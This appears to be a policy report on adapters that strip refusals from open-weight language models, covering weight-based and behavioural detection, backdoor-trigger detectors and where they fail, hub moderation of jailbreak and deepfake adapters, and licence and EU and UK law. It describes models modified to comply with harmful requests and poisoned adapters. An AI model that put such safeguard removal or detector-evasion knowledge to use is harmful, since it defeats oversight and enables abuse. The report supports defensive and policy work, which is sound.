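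A hub can use the declared base model to focus its search on adapters for models that have refusals to remove. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 adapters from Hugging Face for a test, and all five that remove refusals were built on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants. The hub also needs to know the base model to test an adapter's behaviour.

Training data can be an even stronger clue. Uploaders can list the datasets they used, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A dataset of answers to harmful requests would suggest that the adapter is meant to remove safeguards. Lin and colleagues traced uncensored models through their links to both datasets and other models. But uploaders can leave this information out, so the method works best when they document their work.

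### Looking for a pattern in the weights

A hub can also analyse the numbers in the adapter without running the model. The usual first step is to multiply the two thin matrices and split the result into separate directions, in order of strength:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term pushes the adapter's output towards u when the model's internal signal resembles v, and σ sets how hard it pushes. Software can measure how large the σ values are, how evenly the strength is spread across them, and which way the u vectors point. A classifier learns from labelled examples which measurements go with which kind of adapter.

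Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 adapters for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Ten were ordinary adapters trained on good replies. Fourteen were trained by rewarding the worse of two replies, which pushed eight towards harmful answers and six towards unhelpful ones. Paul built another ten mathematically, without training, and four were left over from a pilot study.

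The study reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier separated ordinary adapters from altered ones with an AUC of 1.00, making no errors on the 11 adapters that Paul kept back for testing. It also distinguished every pair of adapter types that Paul compared.

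The test failed completely on adapters made by a method missing from its training data. Paul trained a classifier on the ordinary adapters and those trained to prefer bad replies, then tested it on the mathematically constructed ones. It rated every one of these as healthier than every adapter trained to prefer bad replies, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a hub would need to calibrate the test for each method of making adapters.

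That failure is hard to interpret because the constructed adapters didn't work. At every strength Paul tried, they made the model produce incoherent text. The classifier might still find a working jailbreak adapter made by a new method, but this result is a reason not to assume it would.

The perfect score may also be misleading, because the classifier could have separated the two groups by training method alone. The ordinary adapters had learned by copying good replies, while most of the altered ones had learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The six adapters trained towards unhelpful answers suggest that this may have happened. The classifier rated all six as almost certainly altered, yet they complied with only 15% of harmful requests, compared with 11% for the ordinary adapters. A hub using this test to look for missing safeguards would have wrongly flagged them.

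The study's best evidence comes from comparing adapters trained towards harmful answers with adapters trained towards unhelpful ones, because Paul used the same method and settings for both. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so the weights seem to contain some information about the purpose of the training. But Paul had only five adapters to test this on.

Paul's harmful adapters were also much milder than the ones Lermen and colleagues made for Llama 2. Models with Paul's adapters complied with an average of 27% of requests, while Lermen's adapter for the 70B model removed almost every refusal. A more drastic change might be easier to spot. Among Paul's harmful adapters, larger changes to the weights correlated almost perfectly with higher compliance, although Paul had not planned that analysis.

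### Would the pattern look the same in every adapter?

The image study by Africa and colleagues is larger and better controlled. They trained 957 harmless adapters for one image generator, each on a single subject such as a type of bird or a face of a certain age, and varied the training settings at random. A simple classifier sorted the adapters into seven categories with an average AUC of 0.976, using only the strongest direction, u₁, from each part of each adapter. The team could recover the training settings from the same directions only at close to chance, so the classifier had learned the adapters' subjects rather than how they were trained. Paul's main comparison lacks this control.

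But the team had to train a separate detector for each image generator, and a willingness to answer harmful requests may be harder to detect than a subject. In each of eight professional fields, Arazzi and colleagues measured the difference between the weights of adapters trained with and without safety examples. If missing refusals always looked the same, these differences would point in similar directions, but their average similarity between fields was only 0.028, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

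This result is consistent with the finding that refusal depends on a few directions inside a running model, because different changes to the weights can have the same effect on the signals that pass through them. The experiment also used models that had only been pretrained, so it measured the changes needed to add refusals, and the changes that remove them could be more uniform. Still, a hub would be unwise to rely on one fixed pattern to detect jailbreak adapters.

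### What the search for hidden triggers shows

Similar research on adapters with hidden triggers shows that a test of an adapter's weights can work well on one model and poorly on another. Lelle measured how much the size of the change varied across the parts of an adapter. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, and it took less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

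On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.65. Training starts from random numbers, and at this size the random start caused larger differences than the poison did. On a small Llama model, a related measurement worked perfectly but the original one did little better than chance. A hub would therefore have to choose and calibrate the test for each base model.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned adapters from clean ones on three other models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The weight changes in those poisoned adapters were concentrated in fewer directions. Lelle looked for the same concentration and rejected it as an explanation because the useful signal was in the size of the changes. Both findings could be right for the adapters studied, but the disagreement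 is another reason to doubt that a single pattern exists.

Lelle also tested adapters by running them on a set of sample phrases and looking for odd responses. This worked better across models. The cut-off chosen on the 1.5B model also worked on the larger Qwen model and the small Llama. But when the sample phrases had nothing in common with the trigger, the test missed 13% to 17% of the poisoned adapters at a setting that produced no false alarms.

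### Loading the adapter and testing the model

Jailbreak adapters should be easier to catch by their behaviour than adapters with hidden triggers, because they work on plain requests and the tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. The hub loads the adapter onto its base model, puts a set of harmful requests to it, and counts how many it answers. It then repeats the test with the adapter switched off. Using the attack success rate (ASR), the effect of the adapter is:

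effect = ASR(base model with adapter) − ASR(base model alone)

The subtraction matters because some base models answer many harmful requests even without an adapter. If the hub knows which model to use for comparison, the same test works on whole modified models, which make up most of the uploads with safeguards removed.

The hub also has to check that the answers make sense. In Paul's experiment, a safety classifier labelled 99% of the replies from the broken, constructed adapters as unsafe. GPT-4o judged 300 of those replies and found none of them harmful, because they were repetitive nonsense. A hub that relied on the classifier alone would have wrongly rated these adapters as extremely dangerous.

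The usual objection to running every adapter on test inputs is that it takes too many resources. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes it as too slow for a hub. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) add that such testing depends on having the right prompts and needs repeated review, so it takes more resources as uploads increase. They cite a report that users of Civitai, an image-model hub, trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month.

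A rough calculation suggests that testing every adapter would take a lot of computing time but would still be feasible. If each behavioural test takes ten minutes, the time that Lin and colleagues allowed for installing a whole model, testing 100,000 adapters would take one machine almost two years, or 100 machines about a week. Keeping up with 300,000 new adapters a month would occupy about 70 machines full time. A weight test that takes one second per adapter would get through 100,000 in 28 hours on one processor. The behavioural test could be faster than this estimate, because a machine can load a base model once and then switch between many of its adapters.

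Some image adapters can't legally be tested this way, because generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, even to check an adapter. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore feed random noise into the image model with the adapter attached and record the model's internal activity without producing a picture. Their method could distinguish adapters made for abusive or pornographic images from harmless ones. Classifiers based directly on the adapters' weights sometimes scored higher in their comparison, but these partly relied on features of the particular image collection used to train the adapters, so they may do worse on adapters trained on other material.

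Hubs for language models rarely face this legal problem. They can ask a model for dangerous instructions and delete the reply, but they still need people or software that can judge it.

### Harmless adapters that weaken refusals

The hardest adapters to classify are the ones whose makers never thought about safety. Researchers have known about this problem since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They studied models of that period, but more recent evidence supports their findings.

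Arazzi and colleagues also trained professional adapters on instruction-tuned models. With these adapters, the models complied with 54% of harmful requests on average. Finding the adapters' exact effect would require subtracting the rate for the same models without them. Released chat models of this kind usually comply with far fewer than half of such requests, so a large part of the 54% is probably an unintended loss of safety.

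Their test of real adapters from Hugging Face shows that a raw score can be misleading. An adapter for correcting errors in scanned text gave harmful answers to 80% of misuse prompts, the same as one published to remove refusals. An adapter for writing code scored 69%, while one made to give risky financial advice scored 63%.

These scores don't prove that correcting scanned text destroys safety training. The researchers ran all 14 adapters on raw pretrained networks, which would probably have answered many of the prompts without any adapter. Subtracting the rate at which the base model answers the prompts on its own would correct for this, and the effect of the text-correction adapter might turn out to be close to zero. The refusal-removal adapter also ran on a model it wasn't made for, so its score is weak evidence of its normal effect.

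Subtraction doesn't help when an adapter made for a harmless purpose weakens a safety-trained model as much as a jailbreak adapter would. The hub then has to go back to the evidence that is easier to gather. A medical dataset, a description written for doctors and an account with no similar uploads suggest the weakening was accidental. A dataset of answers to criminal requests, or an account that has published dozens of "uncensored" models, suggests it was deliberate. None of this is conclusive, since a maker may have honest reasons for publishing either kind of adapter and may not state them.

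How much intention matters depends on the hub's rules. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that an adapter's harm depends partly on how people are likely to use it and what the platform is willing to tolerate. A hub that wants to warn users about any model that has lost its refusals only needs to measure the effect, but to penalise people for removing refusals deliberately, it also needs evidence about the maker.

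### How many flagged adapters would be real?

A test that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 500 (0.5%) were made to remove safeguards, and a test catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test would correctly flag 475 adapters and wrongly flag 4,975, so about 91% of its flags would be false alarms.

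| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to remove safeguards | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| All other adapters | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,450 flagged adapters, only 475, or 8.7%, are true cases. In general, if p is the share of adapters made to remove safeguards, s the share of these that the test catches, and f the share of other adapters that it wrongly flags, then:

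share of flags that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

All the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p. But the example shows why a hub couldn't sensibly delete everything such a test flags. Reviewing each flagged adapter for 15 minutes would take about 1,360 hours, or 34 weeks for one full-time employee.

A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, both tests would flag about 451 true cases and 249 false ones, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes would probably overlap. A specialist adapter that accidentally weakens refusals could fail two different sets of harmful questions for the same reason.

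Starting with adapters that have names like "uncensored" is more promising, because true cases are more common among them. If 80% of these adapters were made to remove safeguards, the same test would be correct for 99% of the ones it flagged. The much larger group of unlabelled adapters is harder to screen, because a smaller share of them were made to remove safeguards and most flags would be wrong.

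For half of all flags to be correct in the original example, the test could wrongly flag at most about 0.48% of the other adapters. Small experiments can't establish a rate that low. Lelle's weight test made no mistakes on four clean adapters of the 1.5B model, but a test that wrongly flags about half of all clean adapters could also get that result by chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a hub would have to run the test on about 600 typical harmless adapters without a false alarm.

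## What happens when a hub takes such files down?

Deleting files from a hub makes them harder to find, but copies usually survive elsewhere. The largest known case began in May 2025, when Civitai, a hub for image generators, banned models made to depict real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, its users had reposted more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. No hub seems to have tried to remove language models that don't refuse requests on that scale, and the main hubs' rules don't clearly forbid such models.

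### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' independent archive of companies' terms had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

The policy bans sexual content made without consent, any sexual content involving minors, and terrorist content, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists further bans on content designed to damage or break into systems, and on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas seems to list this as a rule for Australian users.

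None of these clauses mentions removing a model's refusals. The closest is the one on malicious code, which could be read to cover any model that will write malware on request, or only models built or advertised for that purpose. The broader reading could include ordinary models such as the original Llama 3 70B, which often answered requests for help with cybercrime in Volkov's tests.

Hugging Face's actions so far fit the narrow reading better. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Alternatively, the company may never have reviewed most of them.

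Hugging Face's policy allows it to moderate further types of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas. The company could therefore restrict jailbreak adapters without first adding a rule about them.

### From a report to a deletion

To report a repository on Hugging Face, a user picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion on the repository's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it wanted users and repository owners to settle conflicts together, with the company "intervening only when necessary".

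This works well for honest mistakes. The maker of a medical adapter that has accidentally lost its refusals may be glad to hear about the problem, and can add a warning or retrain the adapter. Someone who removed the refusals on purpose has nothing to fix, and other visitors can learn from the discussion that the file works.

If the company steps in, it has several options short of deletion. The table combines the options listed in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, which quotes the current policy, and in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023.

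| Measure | What changes | Who can still get the file |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking | The file loses visibility in trending lists and feeds | Anyone who searches for it or has the link |
| "Not for All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning before the page | Anyone who clicks past the warning |
| Access on request | Visitors have to ask for the files | People whose requests succeed |
| Private repository | The page disappears from public view | The owner and anyone the owner lets in |
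| Disabled access or deletion | The page no longer offers the file | Anyone who already has a copy |

Visitors only have to click "View Content" to get past the warning, which doesn't check their age, and users can turn it off in their settings. ConductAtlas describes it as a disclosure tool that doesn't verify anything. On a jailbreak adapter's page, visitors would mostly take the warning as confirmation that they had found the kind of file they wanted.

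Requiring people to request access can limit who gets a file, but only if someone examines the requests. Palisade Research uses this method to keep its modified Llama models from the general public. But an uploader who wants strangers to have the file can approve everyone, so the hub would have to check requests itself or set conditions for approval.

Hugging Face can also suspend or close an account. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified body that settles such disputes out of court. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no deadlines for handling complaints.

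### Ollama, GitHub and Civitai

GitHub judges AI projects by their purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that support or encourage the use of AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The policy does not list hacking or fraud. Moderators consider context, including a project's documentation, its marketing, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. They could remove an app that uses a safety-removed model to produce extremist propaganda and leave up a general chatbot built on the same model.

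Ollama differs because its library supplies many of the models these projects run. Ollama's *Terms of Service* provide for removing material that infringes copyright. The library has carried Dolphin, the most widely used family of models with their safeguards removed, so the company evidently doesn't remove models just for lacking refusals. A takedown at Hugging Face doesn't affect copies in Ollama's library.

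Civitai's rules used to let uploaders offer models that produced explicit images of people, as long as the sample images were modest. The site banned "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that this applied only to the pictures on display. A similar rule for language models would be just as easy to satisfy, because a jailbreak adapter's download page doesn't need to show any harmful text.

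Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media reports that payment processors had put pressure on the site. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) describes the ban as welcome.

### Adapters that add a person's likeness

People mostly share safety-removed language models whole rather than as adapters, so the best evidence about moderating adapters comes from image generators. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Uploaders had tagged 80% of these models as LoRA adapters. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes of training.

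The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular models from two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,081 that were made to depict real people, and 96% of these targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of the 2,081 (18% of its models in the sample) and Hugging Face hosted 197 (4%).

At the time, Hugging Face's policy banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai had no such explicit rule. But Civitai also specialised in images and let users search by tag, which made it a convenient place for these models. When Civitai banned them, thousands moved to Hugging Face within weeks. This suggests that Hugging Face had hosted few of them more because Civitai was convenient than because Hugging Face enforced its policy.

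404 Media reports that hundreds of people organised the archiving on Discord, a chat service, and that some of them shared software for uploading models in batches. The files on Hugging Face had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them there by searching for a celebrity's name. Users instead went to a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, old link or hash and get a link to the new copy.

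The 5,000 models that 404 Media traced are about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted, so the ban may have made most of them harder to get, although some of the rest could have survived on private computers or other sites. Hugging Face could also have used the archivists' method to find copies. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes, and a hub can automatically compare such a list with its own files. This would find only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its hash.

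### What went and what stayed

For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025), Transformer, an online publication about AI, found dozens of adapters for making pornographic images of female celebrities and sent Hugging Face the links. The company removed some but not all of them. One that stayed up was a video model of an actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most, and Transformer soon found many similar files on them.

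A spokeswoman told Transformer that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. She did not answer when asked whether the company was searching for such files itself.

Eleven months later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the accounts from the first investigation still existed, though some or all of their files were gone. Hugging Face had taken down a model that produced sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, but many other adapters for deepfake pornography remained.

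Transformer also found a user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics. Besides the former cabinet official, the targets on the site included sitting members of Congress and one of the top US judges. The filenames showed that the adapters were for an image model used mainly to generate pornography, and none had an age gate. Transformer sent the links to Hugging Face, which had not replied by publication.

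These investigations show that Hugging Face responds to some reports but misses or ignores other files that plainly break its rules. They can't show how often each happens, because Transformer didn't count all the adapters of this kind or all the removals. But the rules have not kept these files off the site, even when the files' names describe their purpose.

### Models that the hub runs itself

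Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, online demos that let people use a model without downloading it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Spaces for the non-profit AI Forensics. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these image and video Spaces checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers then asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

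The team set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors ask for. These recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of the total) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person.

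Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high. They removed exact duplicates, but anyone who saw the error and tried again in different words would count twice, and they deliberately kept no record of who had sent what. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children passed the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

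The audit covered demos, not adapters, but its findings help explain why moderation is weak. Once someone has downloaded an adapter, the hub can't check what the model produces. In a Space, however, Hugging Face runs the model and could check every picture before the visitor sees it. Spaces have almost no such checks, which suggests that weak moderation is partly due to priorities or resources, and would persist even if hubs had a perfect test for jailbreak adapters.

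### Why a missing refusal is harder to police

A deepfake adapter adds a person's likeness to a model, and its filename often includes that person's name. The person can recognise the file and complain, and if the adapter is for making sexual content without consent, Hugging Face's ban on such content applies. A jailbreak adapter removes a model's refusals and doesn't depict anyone, so no individual has an obvious claim against it.

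Jailbreak adapters are also easier to substitute for one another. Someone who wants images of one person needs an adapter for that person. Someone who wants a model without refusals can usually make do with any safety-removed version of it, whoever made it and whatever format it is in. Suppose there are c interchangeable copies, and a hub finds and deletes each one with probability q. If the deletions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

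1 − qᶜ

If the hub catches 90% of copies, a file with no substitutes has a 10% chance of surviving. With ten interchangeable copies, the chance that at least one survives is 65%, and with 50 it is 99.5%. These figures assume that each copy is caught independently, but a single search for "uncensored" could find many at once. The calculation still shows why the same catch rate is much less effective against adapters that remove refusals, which can substitute for one another, than against adapters that reproduce a particular person's likeness.

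### The arithmetic of removal

Based on the survey by 10a Labs, a purge of language models would delete 11,635 repositories, not counting blends and datasets. Of these, 3,471 were originals and 8,164 were compressed repackagings. The three largest redistributors had published 4,205 of the repackagings (2,905, 936 and 364).

| What the hub deletes | Accounts affected | Repositories deleted | Repositories left |
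|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | At least 1,055 | 3,471 (30%) | 8,164 (70%) |
| The three largest redistributors' repackagings | 3 | 4,205 (36%) | 7,430 (64%) |
| Both | At least 1,055 | 7,676 (66%) | 3,959 (34%) |

Acting against three accounts would therefore delete more repositories than acting against more than a thousand others. 10a Labs concludes that redistribution is the bottleneck in the supply, and that changes there would affect more of what people can download than changes elsewhere.

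That is true of the number of repositories, which is a poor measure of availability. For example, if one safety-removed model has an original and nine repackagings, and two others have only an original each, there are 12 repositories. Deleting the nine repackagings removes 75% of the repositories but leaves all three models available, while deleting the three originals removes only 25% but makes the two models without repackagings unavailable.

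The real figures have the same problem, because most of what the three redistributors published probably also exists as an original, and perhaps as other accounts' repackagings. Deleting their files might therefore remove few models entirely. If the hub deleted the originals instead, the popular models would survive as repackagings, and those nobody had repackaged would disappear from the site. Neither deletion would affect copies in Ollama's library or on people's own machines, and anyone with an automated tool could remove the refusals from the same base model again.

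Availability could also fall by more than the table suggests, because a compressed copy that runs on a laptop is more useful to most people than a full-size original that doesn't. If the largest redistributor disappeared, its many users would at least have to look elsewhere.

Losing that account, which converts models on request, might affect new models more than old ones. New models with their safeguards removed would probably take longer to appear in convenient formats. But others could take over. A community of about 4,000 members already converts models for Apple computers, and a team of three runs another automated service.

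The account with 936 repackagings, 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs gives no reason for the removal but says that copies of the models persist elsewhere. It doesn't report whether people downloaded fewer safety-removed models afterwards. Hugging Face could find out by checking its records for a rise in downloads of the remaining copies when the account disappeared.

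Closing whole accounts would also delete many harmless models, so a hub would do better to delete the individual files. About 80% of the largest redistributor's models are safety-removed, so about one in five of the models deleted with its account would be harmless. The third-largest has published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as repackaged safety-removed models. Closing that account would delete about 70 other models for each of those.

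### What a small file changes

People who share whole models depend on hubs because the files take up a lot of storage and are slow to send. At 15.8 GB each, the most common repository size in Sokhansanj's survey, the 3,471 originals would take up about 55 TB. As adapters of 100 MB each, they would take up 347 GB and fit on one portable drive. One person could keep them all and upload them again after every takedown, or send single files through an ordinary messaging service.

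An adapter still needs its base model, but the hub has no reason to remove that model, which is an official release with many lawful users.

Finding the file is the harder part for users. The Civitai archivists solved this with an index on a separate website, which Hugging Face cannot delete. But moderators can also use any index that is open to strangers. 404 Media's reporter found the re-uploaded models by entering the Zurich researchers' data into the index, and Hugging Face could have done the same. People who share adapters only in private groups are safer from moderators but reach fewer users.

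Some users never need the file, because someone else obtains and loads the model and runs it as a chatbot. 10a Labs found 110 applications on GitHub that mention Telegram, a messaging service where the applications' makers offer safety-removed models as chatbots.

Strict enforcement against whole models could make adapters more popular, because people could no longer rely on hubs to store and deliver whole models for free.

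### Friction and its costs

Moderation will not eliminate every copy of a file. A more realistic aim is to make files take enough time and effort to get that some people give up. 10a Labs linked the growth of applications on GitHub to ease of use, which suggests that effort matters.

Friction is better suited to preventing common, opportunistic abuse than the rare, severe harms that people fear most from open-weight models. The requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded came from people using a free web page, and few involved anyone famous. Some of these people probably wouldn't bother if they had to install software and find an adapter. Someone who has spent months planning an attack is more likely to keep looking, or to use a prompt jailbreak instead.

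Lawful users also give up. Let M be the number of people who would misuse a file and L the number who would use it lawfully. Let m and l be the shares of each group that a measure deters, h the average harm that a misuser would have done, and v the average value that a lawful user loses. The measure does more good than harm if:

M × m × h > L × l × v

Nobody knows these numbers for safety-removed models, but the formula shows what people disagree about. If one user in 100 would misuse the file and the measure deters the same share of misusers and lawful users, the harm from each misuser must be more than 99 times the value to each lawful user for the measure to do more good than harm. That is easier to believe of a model that could seriously help with a weapon than of one that writes crude jokes.

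A hub can improve the balance by choosing measures that deter misusers more than other users. Requiring users to request access might do this, but only if reviewers can tell a security tester from a criminal. Ranking the files lower in search results has little effect on lawful users, who can still get them, but it only stops people who weren't looking very hard.

Hubs do the least harm by removing files whose makers advertise them for crime, like the cyberattack model that Hugging Face took down, because such files have few lawful users. But if hubs delete files based on the text on their pages, makers can change the pages, as the Civitai archivists did. Moderators would then have to test files to find the ones that remove safeguards, and researchers who count safety-removed models by searching for words like "uncensored" would report a fall even if the number had not changed.

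## What do licences and laws say about sharing them?

Sharing a jailbreak adapter for a language model seems to be legal in Britain, the European Union and the United States, unless the person sharing it means it for a crime such as fraud or hacking. Some developers' licences forbid removing safeguards, but usually only the developer can enforce a licence. Lawmakers have begun to ban AI tools according to their purpose, and the new bans cover tools for making sexual images.

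### Permissive and restrictive licences

Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, people can use, change and share a model for any purpose if they keep the required notices. Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 models are released under Apache 2.0, so removing their refusals and sharing the result doesn't breach the licence.

Meta's Llama licence also lets people modify and share the models, but they must follow a policy that bans uses such as fraud, malicious code and weapons development. Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, the policy has also banned deliberately removing safety measures or helping others to do so. Anyone who has accepted the licence for one of these later models breaks it by sharing a jailbreak adapter for that model.

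A clause like this could disqualify a developer from an exemption in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act waives some documentation duties for developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a licence must let anyone alter the model without restriction. It may include proportionate safety terms, but the Commission describes these as limits on use, not on modification. A ban on removing refusals might therefore disqualify a licence, while a ban on building weapons would not. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk.

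### Is an adapter a derivative of the model?

Copyright law usually treats a work as a derivative only if it incorporates protected material from an earlier one. A merged model is fairly clearly a derivative, because it contains the developer's weights with small changes. An unmerged adapter contains none of those weights, and nobody could reconstruct any of the original model from it, although its maker used the weights to train it and it does nothing useful without them.

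No court seems to have decided whether an adapter is a derivative work of the AI model it modifies, but an American appeals court has ruled on similar add-ons for video games. In 1992, it ruled that the Game Genie, a device that altered Nintendo games while they ran, did not create derivative works, because it incorporated no part of a game in permanent form. In 1998, the same court considered files of extra levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions about which pieces to show where. The court still found that they probably infringed copyright, because they described the scenes in detail and continued the game's story.

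Like the level files, an adapter is a permanent file that works only with someone else's product. But it changes how the product behaves while running, much as the Game Genie did, and doesn't describe or continue anything in that product. So the precedents probably favour the adapter's maker, at least in the United States.

Apache 2.0's definition of derivative works excludes anything that remains separable from the original, which seems to include an unmerged adapter. Whether an adapter is a derivative work matters little here, though, because the licence allows any use. Meta's position doesn't depend entirely on that question either, because its policy restricts what people do with Llama, and training a Llama adapter requires using Llama.

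Enforcing a licence is harder. Meta could sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had accepted its terms, and many uploaders use pseudonyms or got the weights from a copy they could download without accepting any terms. Meta could instead claim copyright infringement, even against people who never accepted its terms, and ask the hub to remove the file. But courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them. To remove an adapter, Meta would also have to show that it was a derivative of its model. Licences therefore work better against merged models than against adapters, and most models with their safeguards removed circulate in merged form. People harmed by someone's use of such a model normally can't enforce the licence.

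### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who is normally its developer. It doesn't specify when a person who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original. The modifier counts as a provider if:

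C(modification) > C(original) / 3

C is the number of arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Volkov removed the model's refusals in five minutes on one A100, a processor that can do at most 312 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second. Over 300 seconds, the maximum is:

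(3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 300 = 9.4 × 10¹⁶

The threshold is about 2.6 million times higher. The true gap is larger, because a processor never runs at its maximum speed throughout. The same processor would have to run at full speed for about 24 years to reach the threshold.

Modifying the 70B version took 45 minutes and fell short of the threshold by a factor of about 2.5 million. That factor is nearly the same as for the smaller model because larger models take more computing both to train and to modify, which is why the Commission chose a relative threshold. If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. Volkov's five-minute run would still be at least 350,000 times too small to reach it.

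A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To include the five-minute run, the Commission would have to set it at about one eight-millionth of the computing used to train the original model, which would make almost everyone who trains an adapter for a writing style a provider. Even that threshold wouldn't cover abliteration, which involves no training. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a modification could add, but removing refusals adds very little ability. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

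The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Commission could argue that removing a very powerful model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The argument would be strongest for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the same estimate. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. If that argument succeeded, the modifier would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks.

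Becoming a provider would change little for someone who modifies a less powerful model. They would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties requires the model to refuse any request. An open-source release can remove the duty to document. The duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so they may not cover a hobbyist who uploads an adapter for free.

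Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider behaviour as an alternative in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's research centre. They discuss comparing two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, as well as indirect measures such as computing and data. The choice of measure would decide whether adding a jailbreak adapter makes a new model. Lermen's adapter removed almost all of Llama 2's refusals but hardly changed its exam score. Comparing answers would reveal this change if the questions included harmful requests, but comparing capabilities would miss it.

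### Bans on tools for sexual images

Other laws depend on what a tool is for. The British *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", so an adapter can count as one. The offence also covers things that facilitate the creation of such images, so it shouldn't matter that an adapter needs a base model. Parliament has passed the Act, but the official text gives no date for the offence to take effect.

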